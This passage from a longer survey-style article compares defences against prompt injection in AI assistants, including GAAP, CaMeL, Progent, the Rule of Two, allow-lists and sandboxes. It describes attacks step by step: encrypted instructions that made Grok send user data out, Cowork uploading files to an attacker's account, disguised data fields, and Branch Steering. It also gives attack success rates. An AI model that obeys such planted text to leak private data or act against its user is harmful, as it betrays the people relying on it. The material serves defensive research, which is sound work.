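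GAAP doesn't examine the text of the confirmation, so it may ask about a passport number that isn't there. Accurate annotations make these unnecessary questions less common.

The log also helps with disclosures that the user has forgotten. In another of Stanley and colleagues' cases, a user had allowed GAAP to copy a confidential file into a remote database. She later asked the assistant to read some data from the database and email it to an outsider. The request didn't mention the file, and the model had no information about where the database's contents came from. GAAP found the earlier disclosure in the log and prompted her for permission to share the file with the recipient.

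The log covers only what passes through GAAP. If the user uploads her passport to the airline's website herself, GAAP has no record of it. GAAP can still taint the confirmation as a response from the airline and ask her whether the friend may receive it, but the question won't mention a passport.

### What GAAP guarantees

GAAP's rule can be written as a condition on each call. The taints are all the private items that may have influenced the call, including those from branches, earlier plans and the log. The parties are everyone who would receive data from it. GAAP runs the call only if

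taints(call) × parties(call) ⊆ permissions

The multiplication sign means every pairing of a taint with a party. A call with three taints and two recipients needs six permissions, and one missing permission holds up the call. The model's provider counts as a party whenever a plan sends data to the model.

This condition is the same whatever the model writes. A more persuasive injection may produce a more harmful plan, but it can't turn a refusal into a permission. Hardening makes attacks less likely to succeed, whereas GAAP rules out a defined kind of disclosure as long as its own software, the log and the annotations are correct. Nobody has proved that they are, and Michael and Roesner found no formally verified enforcement in any of the 21 systems, including GAAP. They think verification would be worthwhile because the enforcement code is a relatively small part of an assistant.

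The guarantee doesn't cover private data that the user types into a prompt. The model receives the prompt directly, and GAAP has no label for a passport number in the middle of a sentence. Users are supposed to write "my passport number" and let GAAP fill in the value. In an attack like Reprompt, GAAP would have asked the user before sending a name or location from its database to an unknown server. But the guarantee would not have covered a summary of the user's last conversation, because it consists largely of things the user typed.

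Stanley and colleagues suggest two possible remedies, neither of which is part of the current design. Software could remove private data from a prompt before the model sees it, but the user would have to trust that software to find all of it. Alternatively, GAAP could taint the whole prompt and ask the user whether to share it.

The model's provider can also see the order and timing of prompts. Someone who consults an assistant at three in the morning several nights in a row reveals something about themselves even if every private value stays in the database.

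GAAP's guarantee also does not cover actions that cause harm without any unpermitted disclosure. Planted text could make the assistant cancel the flight, delete a file or place an unwanted order, and GAAP would not block the action if the necessary disclosures were already permitted. FIDES, CaMeL and Progent can each block some of these actions.

Finally, GAAP allows any disclosure that the user has approved, even if the approval was a mistake. The recipient can then do anything with the data. If the user lets the model's provider read the letter from school, GAAP can't stop a dishonest provider from selling it. A stored permission may also cover more than the user remembers. Permission to send information.txt to Alice refers to the file by name, so it could apply to a paragraph that the user adds by hand next month.

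### Seven attacks on twenty tasks

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks. They took some from existing suites, including AgentDojo, and wrote the rest. The tasks included ordering food, preparing a packing list for a trip to Hawaii, filling in part of a tax form and emailing feedback scores. In the revised version of the test, the assistant ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and faced seven injections on each task.

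The injections differed in purpose and in where the assistant encountered them. Some could succeed only in certain tasks. For example, an attack that swaps a phone number for something else needs a task that uses a phone number. The last column shows how many tasks Stanley and colleagues expected each attack to apply to, calculated from their percentages.

| What the attacker wants | Where the planted text is | Tasks to which it applies |
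|---|---|---|
| A list of the user's files, under cover of a fake error | A file | 11 |
| A confidential file, by imitating the user's own instructions | A file | 11 |
| The username, in connection with a discount | A list of outside offers | 2 |
| Whether the user has diabetes, through the choice of tool | A file | 11 |
| The Social Security number, added to emails | An earlier message in the chat | 9 |
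| The phone number, added to every tool call | An earlier message in the chat | 18 |
| The Social Security number in place of the phone number | An earlier message in the chat | 2 |

None of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP. The researchers also tested Conseca and a judging model that reads the assistant's context and decides whether to allow each tool call. Five of the attacks succeeded on some tasks against both.

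An earlier round, with three attacks and the older model GPT-5, shows how the comparison systems failed. Neither stopped the assistant from sending a Social Security number in place of a phone number. Conseca had no basis for blocking what looked like an ordinary email containing a string of digits. The judging model approved the email even though its context showed that the value was stored as a Social Security number. It had also read the planted text, so it was open to the same manipulation as the assistant. GAAP identified the number by its taint, without judging how the email looked.

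The comparison put Conseca at a disadvantage. Conseca was designed to write rules from the user's request, but in the earlier round Stanley and colleagues withheld the request because it is untrusted in their threat model. They gave Conseca only a description of the tools and the database, so its failures in that round are weak evidence of how it performs when the request is genuine.

The tasks also suited GAAP. Stanley and colleagues moved private data out of the prompts and into the database, as GAAP's guidelines require, so the test didn't measure what happens when people type their details into a request. They didn't use AgentDojo's own attacks to test privacy because most try to change something rather than obtain data. GAAP's zero therefore isn't comparable to the zeros CaMeL and FIDES achieved on AgentDojo.

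The tests used a fixed set of seven attacks, which gave 64 combinations of attack and task that could have worked. Two of the attacks account for only two combinations each. Passing these tests is good evidence that the interpreter, the branch taints and the permission check work in ordinary use. An attacker who had studied GAAP would look for an error in an annotation, an operation that loses a taint, or a permission question that a busy person would approve.

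## Withholding private data, untrusted content or outside communication

GAAP needs accurate annotations and attentive users because the assistant it controls still holds private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of these three needs far fewer safeguards. A hijacked model can't steal files it can't reach, and it can't leak what it collects if the assistant can't send anything out.

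Willison regards withholding private data, untrusted content or outside communication as the only safe course for people who build an assistant from different companies' tools. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, and a developer can build on CaMeL, but neither helps someone who connects one company's email reader to another company's web tool.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. It names three properties:

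- A: the assistant can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the assistant can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the assistant can change state or communicate externally.

An assistant may have at most two of these properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the assistant. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

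Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, which concerns only data theft. "Changing state" includes deleting a file or placing an order, so Meta's rule also covers attacks on integrity.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that a spam message could hijack into forwarding the user's inbox. Each of the three permitted combinations has a different drawback:

| Properties kept | Restriction in Meta's example | Drawback |
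|---|---|---|
| B and C | The assistant reads email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | A friend may forward a stranger's text, or lose control of the account |
| A and C | The assistant has no access to sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment | It can't manage the user's real inbox |
| A and B | The assistant emails only trusted recipients, or waits for a person to check each draft | The person may approve a draft without reading it |

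The assistant in the last row still sends email. Meta counts a property as absent once a control limits it, so two assistants that both have "only A and B" can offer very different protection. One may email only a fixed list of recipients, while the other depends on a tired user reading every draft. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures.

The rule allows an assistant to change its combination partway through a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the user's files. The harness must keep communication off for the rest of the session, because any planted text from the web is still in the model's context and could cause the assistant to send out the user's data.

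Starting a new session clears the context, but a planted instruction can still return through the assistant's memory. A developer who relies on separate sessions therefore has to restrict what passes between them.

Meta also concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background work, where asking for approval is disruptive. Personal assistants do much of their work in the background. Meta is researching whether oversight models could give the approvals instead, but an attacker might be able to fool those models too.

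### Giving the model fewer private fields

A developer can reduce property B without removing it. Data minimisation means giving the assistant only the private data that the current task requires.

AirGapAgent, a research design that Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues published in 2024, limits the private data available to the model that talks to outsiders. Before the conversation begins, one model reads the task and all of the user's data, then selects the fields the task requires. A second model receives only those fields and conducts the conversation. If the task is to book a restaurant table, the second model might get the user's name and phone number. A manipulative reply could get that model to misuse those two items, but the model couldn't reveal the user's medical history because it never received it.

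The first model has to predict what the task will require. If the restaurant asks about allergies, the second model doesn't have the answer, and someone has to decide whether to release it. Minimisation is also easier with a profile than with an inbox. A profile is divided into fields such as "phone number", while a single email may contain both a delivery date that the assistant needs and a diagnosis that it doesn't.

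### What a sandbox protects

Developers often run an assistant's code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can reach. The sandbox may be a container, which gives a program its own files and a limited view of the computer, or a virtual machine like the one Muse gives each user. If planted text makes the assistant run destructive code, the damage should stay inside the sandbox and not reach the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

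A sandbox doesn't protect data that is already in the model's context, such as the email the model is summarising or the user's earlier questions. The model can put that data into any tool call, and the data leaks if the tool can reach an outsider.

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft*, which demonstrates an attack of this kind on Grok, xAI's chatbot. A user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains an encrypted instruction. Filters that scan text can't read the instruction, but Grok decrypts it by running code in its sandbox and then follows it. Grok puts the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt from the conversation into a web address on the attacker's server, then opens that address. The user sees no warning.

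The code produced text that entered the model's context, and the data left through Grok's separate browsing tool, so the code did not have to escape from the sandbox. Adversa AI's explanation is that the model trusts the output of its own code more than the same words on a web page.

The researchers made 20 attempts against the web version of Grok 4.5 Fast, and about 40% succeeded, according to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026). With only 20 attempts, this success rate is rough. Most of the failures happened because Grok made decryption mistakes, not because it detected an attack. The researchers tested only the current conversation, so the "chat histories" in Adversa AI's headline are the prompts from one chat. They did not find out whether the attack could reach other chats or Grok's memory.

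Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix and didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that the attack still worked. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier that year, did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. At the end of August, Xakep reported that there was still no patch or temporary workaround.

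The same technique made Gemini produce forbidden text but did not steal data. Rony Utevsky, Adversa AI's lead researcher, told The Register that this was because Gemini's Python code can't reach outside websites. That can't be the whole explanation, since Grok leaked the data through its browsing tool. Still, the comparison suggests an injection does less damage when the assistant has no way to contact the attacker.

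Ars Technica argues that developers can only keep adding guardrails, because language models can't solve the underlying problem. But a guardrail doesn't have to detect the attack to stop it. Adversa AI, which sells software for this purpose, recommends asking the user to confirm every new network destination and showing them exactly what the assistant would send. If no user is present, the harness should refuse the connection. These checks would have interrupted the Grok attack however the attacker had hidden the instruction.

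### When an allowed service carries the data out

A network allow-list applies the same idea without requiring the user's input each time. It lists the domains the assistant may contact, and the harness or the network blocks all others. An attacker's own server would not normally be on the list.

To protect users from data theft by prompt injection, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, by default allowed outgoing web traffic only to a list of specific domains (Willison, 2026). Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could get around the list.

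One of the permitted domains was Anthropic's own, where customers can store files. Instructions planted in a document made Cowork upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account on that domain, where the attacker could retrieve them. The allow-list worked as designed and let the upload through because the domain was approved.

The list failed because it identified the company receiving the data but not the account holder who could read it. Any service where strangers can open accounts, including cloud storage, email and code hosting, has the same weakness. A personal assistant would be of little use without them. To fix this, the harness has to check whose account the data will enter as well as which company runs the service.

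Researchers first found the flaw in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor described it as "acknowledged but not remediated", according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to local files with sensitive information. Following that advice would remove property B under Meta's rule, but working with local files is one of Cowork's main purposes. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that, after the disclosure, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

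### OpenClaw and IronCurtain

OpenClaw, an assistant that people install and run themselves, shows what can happen when an assistant has few restrictions. Users could have it manage their calendar, answer messages and control their browser, all from WhatsApp. Provos reports in *IronCurtain* that within weeks of OpenClaw's sudden rise in popularity in 2026, security researchers found more than 40,000 exposed installations leaking passwords, other credentials and months of private conversations.

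Exposure was a separate problem from prompt injection, because an exposed installation can leak data without any planted text. OpenClaw was also vulnerable to prompt injection, and the security company CrowdStrike published a classification of attacks that could make an OpenClaw assistant act against its owner. The count of installations doesn't show how many people had their data stolen.

Provos designed IronCurtain in response. He wanted a single point that every action has to pass through, so that one program could enforce the rules. IronCurtain offers two ways to arrange this:

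- In Code Mode, the model writes short programs that run without access to files, the network or credentials. They can only request actions from a fixed set of functions.
- In Docker Mode, a complete agent such as Claude Code runs inside a container with no network connection. The container has two exits, one for tool calls and one for requests to the language model.

In both modes, a trusted process outside the sandbox allows each tool call, refuses it or asks the user. When it refuses a call, it returns the reason, which Provos hopes will steer the model back towards the user's request.

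Docker Mode gives the container a fake API key in the right format and keeps the user's real key, which gives access to the language model, outside the container. A proxy outside the container swaps in the real key as each request leaves, so the only API key a hijacked agent can leak is worthless. The same arrangement might have stopped the Cowork attack, which relied on the attacker's own key, if the proxy had refused every key except the fake one. It would not have protected the conversations in an exposed OpenClaw installation, because an agent has to keep them in readable form.

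Users write IronCurtain's policy in plain English. For example, they might allow the assistant to change files in a project but require it to ask before publishing the changes. IronCurtain converts these sentences into fixed rules, so if it converts a sentence incorrectly, the resulting rule will be wrong.

A user can also turn on an automatic approver, a model that accepts an action if the user clearly asked for it in their own words. "Push my changes to origin" is enough to approve publishing the changes, but "go ahead" is not. The approver receives the user's prompt and a cleaned-up description of the action. Provos leaves the approver off by default because it could wrongly approve an action.

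IronCurtain is a research prototype that handles files, version control, web pages and searches, and can take requests over the messaging service Signal. Provos does not list calendar or email tools among its current features, so IronCurtain hasn't yet been tried on many of the tasks that made OpenClaw popular.

### How shipped products restrict their assistants

The makers of mass-market assistants have chosen very different restrictions. The table lists each maker's restrictions, following the order of Willison's three conditions where those conditions apply.

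| Product | What the maker restricts | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that use Apple's models or work with Siri | Apple advises developers to restrict actions through confirmations and authentication | Some convenience, depending on the app |
| Claude Cowork, at its January 2026 release | Outside communication, through a list of domains | Connections to unlisted sites |
| Gemini in Chrome | Private data, untrusted content and outside communication, separately for each task | Access to sites that seem irrelevant, and uninterrupted purchases, messages and sign-ins |
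| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | Outside communication | Live web pages, deep research, agent mode, file downloads, and shopping and finance features |

Apple addressed the problem in *Secure your app*, a session at its developer conference in June 2026. Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* quotes an Apple security engineer who used Willison's three conditions to explain when users are most at risk. The session recommends user confirmations, careful prompt design and authentication.

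Apple told developers that only deterministic controls, which apply the same rule every time, give auditable guarantees, according to NowSecure's *iOS 27 Security* (2026). NowSecure, a security vendor, still expects apps that use these features to meet all three conditions routinely. Apple has thus accepted Willison's account of the problem but left much of the solution to individual developers. Apple's encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but it can't stop Siri from misusing access that the user has granted, as Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out.

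**Google** limits which websites an agent in Chrome can use for each task. Browsers normally keep one site's data away from other sites, but an agent that moves between sites where the user is logged in can carry data between them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins, which are roughly websites. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may read, click and type on sites on the second.

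Suppose the user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online grocer. A gating function with no access to web page content decides which sites are relevant. If an attacker plants an instruction in the recipe to open the user's email, the gating function should reject the email site. Chrome also hides advertisements and other embedded content from unrelated sites, so less untrusted text reaches the model.

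Another fixed check lets the model open a web address it has written itself only if the address is already known and public. This should block a leak like Grok's, because an address containing the user's prompts would not be known in advance. A separate model vets each action using only a description of it. The agent also has to ask the user before it visits sensitive sites such as banks or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before it pays for something or sends a message.

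The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act. Even the full design has the same kind of gap as Cowork's allow-list. The grocer has to be on the second list, but if it publishes customer reviews, strangers can plant text there and read whatever the agent posts. Chrome would then depend on the vetting model or the user to stop the agent from posting private data.

**OpenAI** removes more with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting it announced for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The copies may be out of date or missing.

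Planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, also says the setting can't guarantee that no data will leak. The setting doesn't change memory or file uploads. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where developers can set a separate list of permitted domains.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks connected apps from making live requests or changes that conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators must decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to enable actions that make changes, even in trusted apps, only if they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, a condition the calendar event in the Gemini attack would not have met.

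OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode and recommends it for people who handle sensitive data. But Lockdown Mode disables agent mode, so someone who wants ChatGPT to carry out tasks on websites has to turn it off. They can do this for a single chat, which limits the exposure only if they keep sensitive data out of that chat.

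## Do fixed checks hold when attackers adapt to them?

Lockdown Mode protects data by switching features off. Restoring those features safely requires a check that distinguishes permitted disclosures from forbidden ones. CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and GAAP each provide such a check in ordinary software. Their designers' main argument is that attackers cannot persuade software to change its decision. A hardened model may resist 199 wordings of an injection and obey the 200th, but a rule against emailing unknown addresses gives the same result every time.

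Narisetty and colleagues object to CaMeL's AgentDojo result, and they extend that objection to these checks in general. Most published results, including GAAP's, come from attacks chosen in advance, as did the early results of many defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Narisetty and colleagues' abstract goes slightly too far in making this criticism of every such system, since they acknowledge later in the paper that Progent's designers attacked their own policy-writing model.

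### What an attacker can still aim at

Since persuasive wording has no effect on a fixed check, the attacker has to corrupt the information it relies on, or do harm through a call that the rules allow. That leaves five targets:

- The labels. If a developer forgets to mark a field as untrusted, or a bug drops the mark, the check treats a stranger's text as safe. Narisetty and colleagues note that in FIDES's deployed form, data with no label counts as trusted.
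- The policy's author. Progent's policy-writing model may read untrusted text before it proposes a change to the rules.
- The values inside a permitted action. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer that the user really did request, but that goes to a bank account the attacker supplied. This attack needs no planted instruction at all.
- The choice between planned branches. A false answer from the quarantined model can send a program down a path that the planner wrote for a different situation.
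- The user's approval. A check that asks the user is only as good as the user's answer.

Some successful attacks violate a system's security guarantee, and others cause harm that the guarantee doesn't cover. An injection that added a tool call to CaMeL's program would prove that CaMeL was faulty, but one that only made the assistant report a false due date would not. Programmers can stop the first kind of attack by fixing a bug, whereas the second calls for a stricter policy or a different design.

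### An adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues attacked the model that writes Progent's policies. They ran Progent on three of AgentDojo's four settings, using the first eight user tasks in each. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both operated the assistant and wrote the policies. The adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already authorised step in the user's task, to try to get the model to add it to the permitted actions.

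| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace results don't show whether Progent helps, because no attack worked there even without a defence. In the run the researchers examined, Qwen read the injection in a calendar entry but ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding the workspace results, the three means are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, so Progent still cut attack success about sixfold. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one, but the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% is about four extra successes in 216 attempts.

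These figures favour Progent, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise meant to fool the policy-writing model also made the assistant less likely to carry out the attacker's action. If so, many attacks failed before Progent had anything to block.

They also tried only one attack template on one weak model. They did not optimise the attack's wording automatically or try to reach the attacker's goal using only tools that the rules already allowed. The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness set to zero, so they show that the result is reproducible without showing that it applies more generally. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company is building its own products on this kind of defence.

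The Progent paper had reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for its own adaptive attacks, with GPT-4o as the model, and the two sets of results agree.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks. Its targets include Progent, DRIFT (in which a model checks each action against a planned sequence), and a defence that checks where each argument of a tool call came from. The researchers ran the last of these with its designers' own code and policies. They optimised their attacks against a different auxiliary model from the one in the final evaluation, so they describe the success rates as a lower bound. An attacker who knew which model wrote a company's rules could tune the attack to that model.

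### False data in place of instructions

When an assistant fetches an email, the harness gives the model a record with several fields. The email service fills in the sender, and the stranger who wrote the email controls the body. Software easily keeps these fields separate, but the model receives them as one run of text.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fill an untrusted field with text that imitates the structure around it, so that the model reads part of the text as a separate record that appears to come from a trusted source. For example, a stranger's email might appear to contain a second email from the user's friend Alice. If the user has asked the assistant to send a file to the address in Alice's latest message, the assistant sends it to an address the attacker chose.

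The idea that false data can have the same effect as an instruction predates Choi and colleagues' work. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that copies a phishing link from a news page into an email the user asked for. Choi and colleagues add the step of disguising the false data as information the model has good reason to trust, such as the sender of a message or the record of an earlier tool call.

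The first tests covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own, outside any assistant. The attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON, a common format for structured data, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on simplified web pages. The imitation did not have to be exact, because models often accepted punctuation that ordinary software would have rejected.

The researchers then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an assistant based on GPT-5.2, with and without defences:

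| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant relies on GPT-5.2's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A detector scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model judges whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | A planner delegates to separate executors | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Real fields carry a code that the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
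| CaMeL without policies | The planner never reads untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | CaMeL also tracks labels and applies policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit tools and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | CaMeL also tracks what a program's branches reveal | 0% |

AgentDojo's 935 ordinary instruction attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against any of these set-ups, and 0.2% of the time against the undefended assistant. Because the model already resists almost all of these attacks without a check, a near-zero success rate is weak evidence that a check works.

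The detector flagged 326 of the ordinary attacks but none of the 108 new ones, which contain no instruction to detect. AlignmentCheck also had difficulty because the assistant's actions fit the user's request. Progent stopped an attack when its rules happened to restrict the value the attacker had changed. Random field names helped when the assistant had to find a particular field, but not when it processed a whole list. For example, a false transaction could still affect the total of a payment history.

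Choi and colleagues did not tailor the 108 attacks to each defence, so this is a static test of a new kind of attack. An attacker who studied Progent's rules might succeed more than 22.2% of the time. The same objection applies to CaMeL's zero in strict mode, as it did to its earlier zero on AgentDojo. The attacker must also know how the harness formats data, but the researchers worked this out for several commercial products.

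Text in a product review made three browser assistants, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click a button the attacker had chosen instead of the one that loads more reviews. The attacker could choose the button that buys the product. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

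Asking the user to confirm actions didn't help much. Claude in Chrome requested confirmation before clicking but didn't say which element it would click or why. Three coding assistants also asked before running a command, but their explanations relied on the same false data. A confirmation prompt gives the user a better chance of catching an attack if ordinary software fills in the real destination, as GAAP does when it displays the recipient's address.

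### A lost label in CaMeL

In Choi and colleagues' test, CaMeL's policies made almost no difference in normal mode. The published percentages work out to 25 successes in 108 attacks with the policies on and 27 with them off. The researchers found that the labels disappeared when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, so the policies had no labels to check.

CaMeL's guarantee is supposed to cover this failure. Its defence of Bob's document depends on the address keeping the label of the meeting notes it came from. Choi and colleagues concluded that the failure was a bug in the implementation and reported it to CaMeL's designers. The ordinary AgentDojo attacks could easily have failed to expose the bug, since so few of them succeeded against any version of the assistant.

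The 25.0% rate without policies is consistent with CaMeL's guarantee, which in that set-up covers only which actions can happen and in what order. The attacks worked by changing values. Progent's 22.2% rate is also consistent with its guarantee, because the harmful calls satisfied the rules in force. Better rules might have stopped those calls, but someone would have had to foresee which values needed restricting.

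Strict mode shows that correct labels and precise policies can stop this kind of attack. But with no attack present, the assistant completed 36.5% of tasks in strict mode, compared with 86.5% when undefended. Some attacks may have failed only because the assistant couldn't get far enough into the task.

### Steering an assistant that clicks

Precise policies are much harder to write for an assistant that operates a graphical interface. A call to send an email specifies the recipient, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same click might close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious website.

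Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of assistant and left out its security policies for that reason. The planner must prepare for whatever might appear on the screen, and its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. A quarantined vision model then examines the screen, and its answers determine which branch runs.

In an attack that the researchers call Branch Steering, someone who controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, misleads the vision model into selecting the wrong branch. In one version they tried, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a routine for dismissing such notices, so the assistant clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In the other version, they altered an advertisement's pixels so that the vision model returned the wrong place to click.

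The researchers then tested two extra checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught the false notice in simple advertisements but missed it in more elaborate ones, where the attacker also controlled the relevant code. The other used independent models to confirm what the first model had seen. These models could not reliably tell false cookie notices from real ones without disrupting legitimate tasks, and the altered pixels got past them even when the researchers tuned the check to favor security heavily over usefulness.

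Both checks rely at least partly on a model's judgement of how things look, so their failure doesn't show that attackers can get around a fixed rule. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee held throughout, since neither attack added an action to the program, but the program already included "click on the cookie notice", which the attacks could exploit.

The harm depends on what else the program contains. Cookie notices are easy targets because almost every plan for a browser task handles them the same way. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would have to predict a much more specific plan and make the vision model give several false answers that fit together. Foerster and colleagues suggest combining the fixed plan with restrictions in the browser. With a list of permitted websites, like the one Google describes for Chrome, the browser could block the attacker's site even after the assistant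 clicked on the advertisement.

### One assistant instructing another

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail to carry over when several assistants work together, even if each runs CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates this with a coordinating assistant that delegates to two others, one with access to a database and one that sends messages.

The user asks for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contains a planted instruction to email the same information to an outsider. The database assistant returns its result to the coordinator, whose quarantined model summarises it. The database assistant's planner and the coordinator's planner don't read the planted text, so both assistants follow their original programs. The coordinator then puts the summary into its request to the messaging assistant, which treats that request as coming from its user.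 Its planner reads the planted instruction and writes a program that sends the message to Julie and the email to the outsider.

Each assistant met its own guarantee, but the coordinator passed on an untrustworthy request. The researchers prove that this weakness exists in any system that has more than one assistant and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, if the assistants can freely pass tool results to each other. In such a system, some legitimate request will let untrusted text shape a later plan.

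The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between assistants into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner can read the instruction, but anything derived from a tool's result must be passed in a variable that the planner can't read. The interpreter enforces this division and preserves the labels, so security policies can still apply in the receiving assistant.

In tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among several assistants, the attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 tests, and these successes all exploited the boundary between assistants.

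That rate probably understates the danger, because the attacks came from AgentDojo and weren't designed to cross a boundary. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. The researchers also set no security policies, so they tested only whether untrusted text could change the assistants' actions, not whether it could corrupt the values in a permitted action.

### Simplified checks in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, reports the least favourable figures for checks outside the model. It has 40 tasks, such as repairing software and organising files, and 56 attacks. For each of five models, the researchers ran 200 attack-task combinations with no defence, with a CaMeL-style check and with a version of Progent.

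| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style check | Progent-style check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither check clearly reduced the attack success rate for any model. In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence intervals with and without the check overlapped. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose attack success rate was higher with the Progent-style check. Its low rate without a defence may be misleading, because Nguyen and colleagues attribute the same model's low score in the main benchmark to a cost limit that cut its runs short.

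As Nguyen and colleagues caution, these results don't show that the full versions of CaMeL and Progent fail. The simplified CaMeL had no isolated planner, quarantined model or interpreter. Its agent read everything, including the planted text, and a filter then checked the agent's commands against rules derived from the user's request.

Progent was a poor fit for a different reason. Its rules apply to individual tool names and arguments, but an agent at the command line writes free-form commands that can combine several operations. The researchers therefore had to break each command into parts before applying any rules. It is hard to tell a harmful command from a legitimate one when both edit the same project file.

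The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. A language model read each run and counted the agent as compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal, even partially. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the agent's command was blocked. This measure suits defences that change what the model decides to do better than it suits checks outside the model, which are supposed to work even when the model decides wrongly. The trained Meta-SecAlign models did much better on it, with attack success rates 55% and 74% lower than their base models.

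INFUSE gives a reason to distrust products that borrow only the idea of a policy check, because a filter on commands may add very little protection without the separation and tracking behind it.

### A test that could settle the dispute

A convincing test would run the designers' own code for a complete system, with its rules and labels fixed before the attack begins. An independent team would receive the code, rules and labels and have time to study them.

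The team should then replace the model with one that follows the attacker's instructions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a scale of attackers, from a naive one, through one who remembers which attempts the defence blocked, to a fully compromised model that obeys every injection, tries every variation and floods the user with approval requests. If an attack fails with a fully compromised model, the failure can't be due to the model refusing to follow the injection. That possibility is the main doubt about Narisetty and colleagues' result.

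Which model the attacker should replace in a test depends on the guarantee being tested. For CaMeL, the attacker would replace the quarantined model, because CaMeL assumes that the attacker controls neither the planner nor the user's request. For Progent, the attacker would replace the model that runs the assistant and, in a separate test, the model that proposes new rules. GAAP claims to protect private data from any model, so its test should let the attacker control everything the model writes.

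Attacks should be scored by their outcomes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes comparing every executed action that has outside effects with what the user's request authorised, without input from the defence. An attempt that the system blocked would then count as a failed attack. For private data, the scorer would also need to record who received which data.

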